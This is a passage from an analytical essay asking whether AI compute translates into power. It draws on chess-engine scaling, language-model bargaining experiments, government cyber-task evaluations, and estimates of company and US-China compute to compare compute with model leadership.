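| 43 minutes against 21 | 19 percent | 77 percent | 4 percent | 0.42 |

Under the usual scoring, which counts a draw as half a win, doubling one copy's time helped much less in longer games. But among games that had a winner, the copy with more time still won 81 percent of the longest ones, compared with 89 percent of the shortest. It also avoided defeat in about 95 percent of games in every match. The value of the extra time therefore depends on what each side needs. A weaker side that needs only a draw, as a state may need only to survive, got at least a draw in 81 percent of the longest games.

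Adding processors helps chess programs somewhat less than adding time. In tests listed in *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish chess project, a copy with eight times as much time as its opponent won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5. That gives an *s* of about 0.6. A copy that used eight processor threads for the original time gained about 82 percent as many Elo points. The gain from doubling the threads also shrinks as their number grows. In *Elo gain by core doubling*, fastgm's test of an older version of Stockfish, going from one thread to two added 91 points and going from 32 to 64 added 47.

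Better software can outweigh a large lead in computing time. In games that started with ten seconds on the clock, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well. For games that started with a minute, the Stockfish project estimates that it needed 16 times as long, but the tests stopped at eight times, when Stockfish 17 was still ahead. A factor of 16 is more than twice the American lead over China in compute. However, the two versions came out about three years apart, while rival AI developers are usually only months apart.

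### Language models that bargain

Most bargaining experiments compare different models, so they show the value of a better model, not of a larger supply of compute. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), agents negotiated the prices of consumer goods. Larger Qwen models got better prices than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers, and the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded real possessions on behalf of participants, who later met to swap them. Anthropic ran four markets at once. In two, every participant was represented by Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. The stronger model made better deals, and the people who lost out didn't notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

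Longer reasoning does not reliably help when an agent lacks information. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested six models at a game in which one agent asks questions to narrow down 1,024 candidates over ten rounds. The models used about 30,000 to 134,000 tokens per game, but those that used more did not do consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the fewest, split the candidates exactly in half by asking about first letters. These results show that counting tokens can be a poor way to rank different models, though a given model might still do better by thinking longer, since the models tested differ in many other ways.

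Bargaining agents may also fail to use what they have worked out. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could mostly infer what the other side wanted but did not use this to plan concessions over several rounds. Opening offers influenced the outcome more.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared agents with a mathematically rational bargainer in supply-chain deals where each side had private information. When the seller moved first, the agents reached a deal 99 percent of the time but took twice as many rounds as the rational bargainer. After accounting for value lost to delay, they kept 66 percent of the possible value, while the rational bargainer kept 93 percent. More compute would help these agents only if it made them settle sooner or plan better.

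### Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity

The best evidence on inference compute outside games comes from cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with the security company Irregular to test models on simulated attacks with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8 percent of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

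Runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. Small groups can afford that, so a single attempt does not need a large stock of chips. A large stock matters more to an actor that wants to examine thousands of systems at once.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80 percent chance of success. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased it from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older models did. The benefit was greatest where an agent could check its own work, as in programming. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

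In another study, AISI tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. A year and a half of model progress made a much larger difference. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. If GPT-4o had gained the full 59 percent from the larger budget, it would have completed only 2.7 steps.

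These tests measure success against fixed targets rather than a defender who is also spending compute. Defenders can use the same models. When AISI had several of these models examine its own systems, all found weaknesses worth fixing, and AISI expects larger budgets to reveal more.

Equal compute need not give attackers and defenders equal chances. Suppose a system has 20 flaws and that each side independently finds 30 percent of them. If the defender repairs what it finds and the attacker needs only one remaining flaw, the chance that the attacker finds one is

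$$1-(1-0.3\times0.7)^{20}\approx 0.99$$

To reduce that to an even chance, the defender would have to find about 89 percent of the flaws. In AISI's illustration, a model's success rate rises from 5 percent at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million, or about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens. If the search for flaws improved at that rate, the defender would need about eleven doublings, or roughly 2,000 times as many tokens.

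However, the assumption that the two sides search independently favors the attacker. If both run the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first can fix many of them before the attacker looks. The defender can do this before releasing the software. So the winner may depend more on who searches first than on who has more compute.

### Planning depth and traps

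A small lead in compute might sometimes decide the outcome. Pruet and colleagues define a planner's horizon as how many decisions ahead it can reliably judge consequences, given its time and compute. They expect results to jump once that horizon is long enough for the planner to see a trap.

A side that plans further ahead than its opponent can set traps as well as avoid them. Suppose it gains 10 if the opponent falls into a trap and loses 2 if the opponent declines. The trap is then worth setting if it has more than a one in six chance of working. A side that thinks its opponent is short-sighted therefore has reason to set many traps, and Pruet and colleagues warn that AI would make them easier to set. An opponent could see the traps as escalation even if nobody intended to escalate.

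The better a planner is at ignoring bad options, the further ahead it can look with extra compute. In a search from the opening position of chess, Stockfish 17 examined about 630,000 positions to reach a depth of 20 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and 6.3 million to reach a depth of 30. Ten times the work added ten moves of depth, whereas a planner that considered every possible sequence would have gained only one or two. The older Stockfish 9 needed 6.7 million positions to reach a depth of 20, so better software added about as much depth as a tenfold increase in work. Both programs skip most lines of play, so they can miss possibilities within the depth they reach.

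Jones looked for sudden improvements in Hex and found that winning rates rose smoothly with compute on every board. Board games are full of traps, so if traps made results jump, we might expect to see it there.

The two findings are compatible because a win rate averages over many games with traps of different depths. Suppose a trap is equally likely to close anywhere from 5 to 25 decisions ahead. Looking two decisions further then raises the chance of seeing it by 10 percentage points. In any one contest, those two decisions either reveal the trap or make no difference. An index could therefore give accurate odds over many contests and still be badly wrong about a single war.

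A threshold appears in one of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An actor able to use 40 million tokens might therefore succeed where one with 20 million could not, but having twice as many might add little once both had enough to finish. Nobody has yet shown that military planning has similar thresholds.

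### From closed games to real rivalry

Board games leave out much of what decides conflicts between states. Both players see the whole board, start from nearly equal positions and have fixed amounts of compute. Jones also had each pair of players swap sides to cancel the advantage of moving first.

States rarely start from equal positions. A common way to account for this is to multiply one side's strength by a factor for its advantages, such as a mountain border or a larger army. Cancelling a tenfold disadvantage in compute takes a tenfold advantage in position if *s* is 1, but only a 3.5-fold advantage if *s* is 0.55, as in Connect Four.

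Hidden information weakens the comparison further. A chess program can calculate the consequences of any position because it can see all the pieces. A planner with ten times the compute still can't calculate where a submarine is if no sensor has detected it. But Pruet and colleagues note that some secrets are facts about the physical world, which a rival could discover by thinking. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before outsiders discovered it independently and published it. Compute should help more with such secrets than with what ministers said in a private meeting, although AI may become good at guessing that too.

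Elo ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Jones points out that this fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings are uninformative. If one kind of cyber force is good against a centralized army, the army is good against a guerrilla force, and the guerrillas are hard for the cyber force to find, then no single ranking by compute can predict all three contests.

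Alliances matter more when *s* is high, and could then remove the largest actor's advantage. Suppose three actors have 10, 6 and 5 units of compute. If *s* is 1, the largest has a 48 percent chance of beating the other two, whether they compete separately or pool their compute. If *s* is 2, its chance is 62 percent when they compete separately but only 45 percent when they pool their compute.

Finally, unlike a chess program, a state can reduce its opponent's compute during the contest by bombing data centers, blocking deliveries of chips or persuading a cloud company to end a lease. If *s* is 1, a tenfold lead in compute gives a 91 percent chance of winning, but the side with less compute would make the contest even if it destroyed nine tenths of the leader's chips, which it might be able to do with missiles it already had.

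## Whether compute has tracked leadership among AI companies and states

AI companies and their home countries already compete for customers and for the best model, so a compute index can be checked against who leads, although it has not yet been tested in a war. If compute is a form of latent power, the competitors with the most compute should usually be ahead. Among companies, compute matches leadership only loosely. The gap between the United States and China is large in compute but much smaller in models.

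### How much compute each company has

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column gives each company's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as of September 1, 2026.

| Company | Compute, December 2025 (H100e) | 90 percent interval | Best model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 161.7 |
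| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 162.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 155.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 156.2 |

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that figure into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI rented Nvidia's various chips in the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, after a delay of up to six months for installation. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the number from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill and typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million H100 equivalents.

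The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo from OpenAI to its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less calculation per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. Reported spending points to a lower total, since Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. If its compute had been in the same proportion, Anthropic would have had about 0.73 million H100e and ranked fourth.

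Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, so Epoch AI had to guess how they divide them. Google owned about 5 million H100e. Roughly 69 percent of that was running by the end of the year, and DeepMind probably used 46 percent of the running chips:

$$4.98\ \text{million}\times0.69\times0.46\approx1.58\ \text{million}$$

DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds, so it may have had more compute than OpenAI or less than Anthropic. The estimate for Meta is similarly uncertain, because Meta uses about half of its running chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimate for SpaceXAI, which had most of its compute in two data centers in Memphis.

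Partial figures for 2026 suggest that the ranking of AI companies by compute is changing. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, but some forecasters expect Anthropic to have as much compute as OpenAI by December, with 5 to 6 gigawatts each, according to Epoch AI.

### Compute and the best model

The five companies form ten pairs, and in seven of them the company with more compute had the better model. In Beckley's test, the side with the higher CINC score also won 70 percent of wars. The result for companies is weak evidence, because a random ranking of five companies would do at least as well about one time in four.

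In the three misses, Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI and Google with less compute than either, and SpaceXAI scored higher than Meta. Two of these could be measurement errors, since Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart, SpaceXAI and Meta were within a tenth of a point, and each score has an interval several points wide. Anthropic's lead of more than five points over Google is harder to attribute to measurement error.

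Google's deficit was partly due to the timing of its releases. Its best score in September came from a model in its faster, cheaper Flash series. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 on a refitted version of the index, according to Epoch AI. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169. The best score rises by about 14 points a year, so Google was then two or three months behind.

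The leader also depends on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that when GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, it led in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, placed both models at the top of the index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering.

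Before asking whether compute failed to predict these results, we need to know how large a lead it should produce. Suppose that everyone's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock has, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given model every eight months, which is the same as a 2.8-fold gain a year. Together they multiply what a developer can do by about 9.3 a year. A developer with 9.3 times its rival's compute should then be one year ahead, and in general

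$$\text{expected lead in months}=12\times\frac{\ln(\text{ratio of compute})}{\ln 9.3}$$

OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, which should have given it a lead of five to six months. It led by 5.5 points, or slightly less than five months. OpenAI had 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, which should have been worth only two months, too little for the index to detect reliably. Google's extra compute should have put it one to two months ahead of Anthropic, but it was more than four months behind. Differences in compute among the top three companies are too small to outweigh differences in methods, staff and release dates.

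Compute also takes time to affect models. A developer has to install the chips, run experiments on them, train a model and test it, so compute from December 2025 is a reasonable match for models released in mid-2026. SpaceX has since enlarged its Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee, which has more computing capacity than any other in the world. (Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) places it second by electric power, with 946 megawatts, behind the 1,037 megawatts of a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.)

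SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, still scored about six points below Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. If SpaceXAI's next models close that gap, delay may explain much of why it was behind. Otherwise, the company with the world's largest data center will lack the best model, although it rents out some of its capacity.

Compute tracked leadership more closely in the previous year's figures. At the end of 2024, DeepMind had about 420,000 H100e, OpenAI 386,000 and Anthropic 209,000. A year later, OpenAI's best model scored 155.1, DeepMind's 153.1 and Anthropic's 150.0, so Anthropic came third with much less compute than the other two. Anthropic took the lead in 2026, after its compute had grown 5.7-fold in a year, faster than OpenAI's or DeepMind's. Probably the extra chips improved its models and promising models also attracted the money for chips.

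Meta is the clearest case of a company whose compute did not produce a good model. By late 2024 it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train leading models. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133, below the 142 that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored in February.

Comparing these five companies cannot show how strongly compute affects quality in general, because all five have a great deal of it. Outside this group, the French company Mistral scored 142.5 with its April 2026 model. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, scored 143.1 in June, five days before Anthropic released a model that scored 162.5. A developer probably needs a lot of compute to compete for first place, but among developers that have it, the amount predicts little about which one wins.

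### Compute and revenue

Revenue is harder to compare because Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising. A ranking by total revenue would put both far above OpenAI and Anthropic for reasons that have little to do with their best models.

The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, ranks Anthropic first in sales of AI to businesses, OpenAI second and Google third. Epoch AI doubts the firm's estimates of exact market shares but agrees with the order. Anthropic had the least compute of the three.

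Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. If its compute grew at OpenAI's earlier pace of fourfold a year, it less than doubled over those months, and most of the rise in revenue must have come from earning more per chip. The company then used its revenue to obtain more chips. Its compute spending reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, and it leased a data center from SpaceX. Much of the influence therefore ran from revenue to compute, so a close match between the two at the end of 2026 would not show that compute had produced the revenue.

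### American and Chinese compute

The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent, a much larger gap than the one between leading companies. In late 2025, *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cited earlier Epoch AI estimates of 70 and 15 percent, and a RAND finding that the American lead in clusters of high-performance chips might be as much as tenfold. China's share may not really have fallen from 15 to 10 percent, because Epoch AI's datasets count different things.

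The gap between individual sites is even wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centers in China. They identified the cooling equipment on each building from satellite images and used it to estimate how much power the servers inside could draw. Moving fans and water vapor showed which buildings were operating. They then assumed those buildings were filled with the chips Huawei was selling four months earlier, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

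The Horinger campus has an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100e, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that the campus reached 81,000 H100e when a building opened in August 2026, and projects 141,000 in early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the largest American site had reached 80,000 in August 2024, so by this measure China was about two years behind.

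Chinese models are much closer than that. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model to take first place on the index in that time was American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

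In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one set of tests for building web pages and other interfaces. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40 percent less. K3 scored 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level OpenAI had first passed in March, which put K3 between four and five months behind.

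### Why a sevenfold gap means a lag of months

The contrast is less puzzling than it looks, because everyone's compute and methods improve so quickly. The formula for the expected lead between companies gives these results for the two countries:

| Basis of comparison | American lead in compute | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 to 1 | 14 months |
| Shares of world compute | 7.2 to 1 | 11 months |
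| Same shares, with a million rented H100e added for China | 4.5 to 1 | 8 months |

The last row uses a South China Morning Post estimate that Chinese companies can use about a million H100e through foreign cloud services in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, gives both figures. With this compute included, the expected lag matches CAISI's measurement and is a month longer than Epoch AI's average. The agreement is partly luck, since the figures come from different dates and the formula assumes that methods are equal and that the best developer in each country has the same share of that country's compute. But a lag of seven or eight months is roughly what we should expect from this difference in compute, so it is not evidence that compute is unimportant.

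Learning from American work may account for some of the rest. Chinese developers read the same published research and have used the outputs of American models to train their own. If they relied heavily on imitation, we would expect them to follow closely, rarely lead, and do worst on tasks where there was less to copy. The record since 2023 fits the first two expectations. On the third, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. However, a shortage of compute for training on such tasks, or a decision to concentrate on something else, could produce the same weakness.

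The commentator Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that in November 2026 Washington and American AI companies acted simultaneously against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the copying of model outputs. He expects the American lead of three to six months to grow to nine. If it does, the lead alone will not show whether losing the chips or the outputs set Chinese developers back more.

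Another explanation is that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, describes growing use of Chinese models designed to need less compute. Without rented chips, Chinese developers would need to get 1.6 to two times as much from each chip as American developers do to cut the expected lag from 11 months to seven or eight. K3's low price doesn't show that they do, because its developer could be accepting a smaller profit. K3 is also a large model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Epoch AI argues that Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

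Benchmarks may also make models look closer than they are. Caixin Global (2026) reports Stanford's finding that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart. But a small difference can matter a great deal near the top of a scale, where a model that answers 99 percent of questions correctly makes a third as many mistakes as one that answers 97 percent. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and studying data centers, no model reliably met its standards. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, whereas open-weight models struggled even with those. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these results suggest that the gap is wider in useful work than in scores.

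The effect of China's chip shortage may also be delayed. Models released in 2026 depend on chips that developers obtained in 2025 or earlier, and China's supply is falling further behind. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates Nvidia's output at roughly 25 times Huawei's. If the two countries' total chip stocks ever differed by that much, the formula would give a lag of about 17 months.

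Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output for now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-speed memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's chips to go from nearly three times to nine times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise argues that China's shortage will get worse. It warns that American policy could reverse this, because exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. Any delayed effect of American chip controls is still a forecast. In July 2026, almost four years after the first controls on AI chips, K3's lag was close to the smallest on record.

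### How many copies each side can serve

Defenders of compute also reply that the best model is the wrong measure of leadership. A developer needs only part of a large stock of chips to train one excellent model, and the rest determines how many copies it can run. If China and the United States had equally good and efficient models and used the same share of their chips for inference, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies.

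The best evidence for this would be the number of tokens each country serves at a fixed standard of quality. The earlier estimates of each country's daily tokens cannot test it because they started from the country's stock of chips. Evidence of rationing depends less on chip counts. In September 2026, Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded its supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Chinese buyers evidently wanted to run or train more AI than their chips allowed.

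But American companies were short of chips too. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and Anthropic may have paid well above the usual rate for SpaceX's data center. A country with an enormous supply of chips can still have a shortage if its demand is larger. Price also limits access. Kan and colleagues note that many tasks already don't justify the cost of Fable 5.2.

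China's own chips may do more to increase the number of AI copies it can run than to improve its best model. According to Hugging Face, Chinese chips already run popular models for users but are only beginning to power training. Buggy software can ruin a training run that lasts months, but it may do much less harm on a server that handles separate requests.

However, the number of copies of a Chinese model also depends on chips outside China. Moonshot planned to release K3's parameters for anyone to download, so a bank in Brazil or a ministry in France could run thousands of copies on hardware that China doesn't own or control. Those copies would spread Chinese technology and perhaps Chinese influence, but Beijing could not redirect them in a crisis because they would be working for the bank or the ministry.
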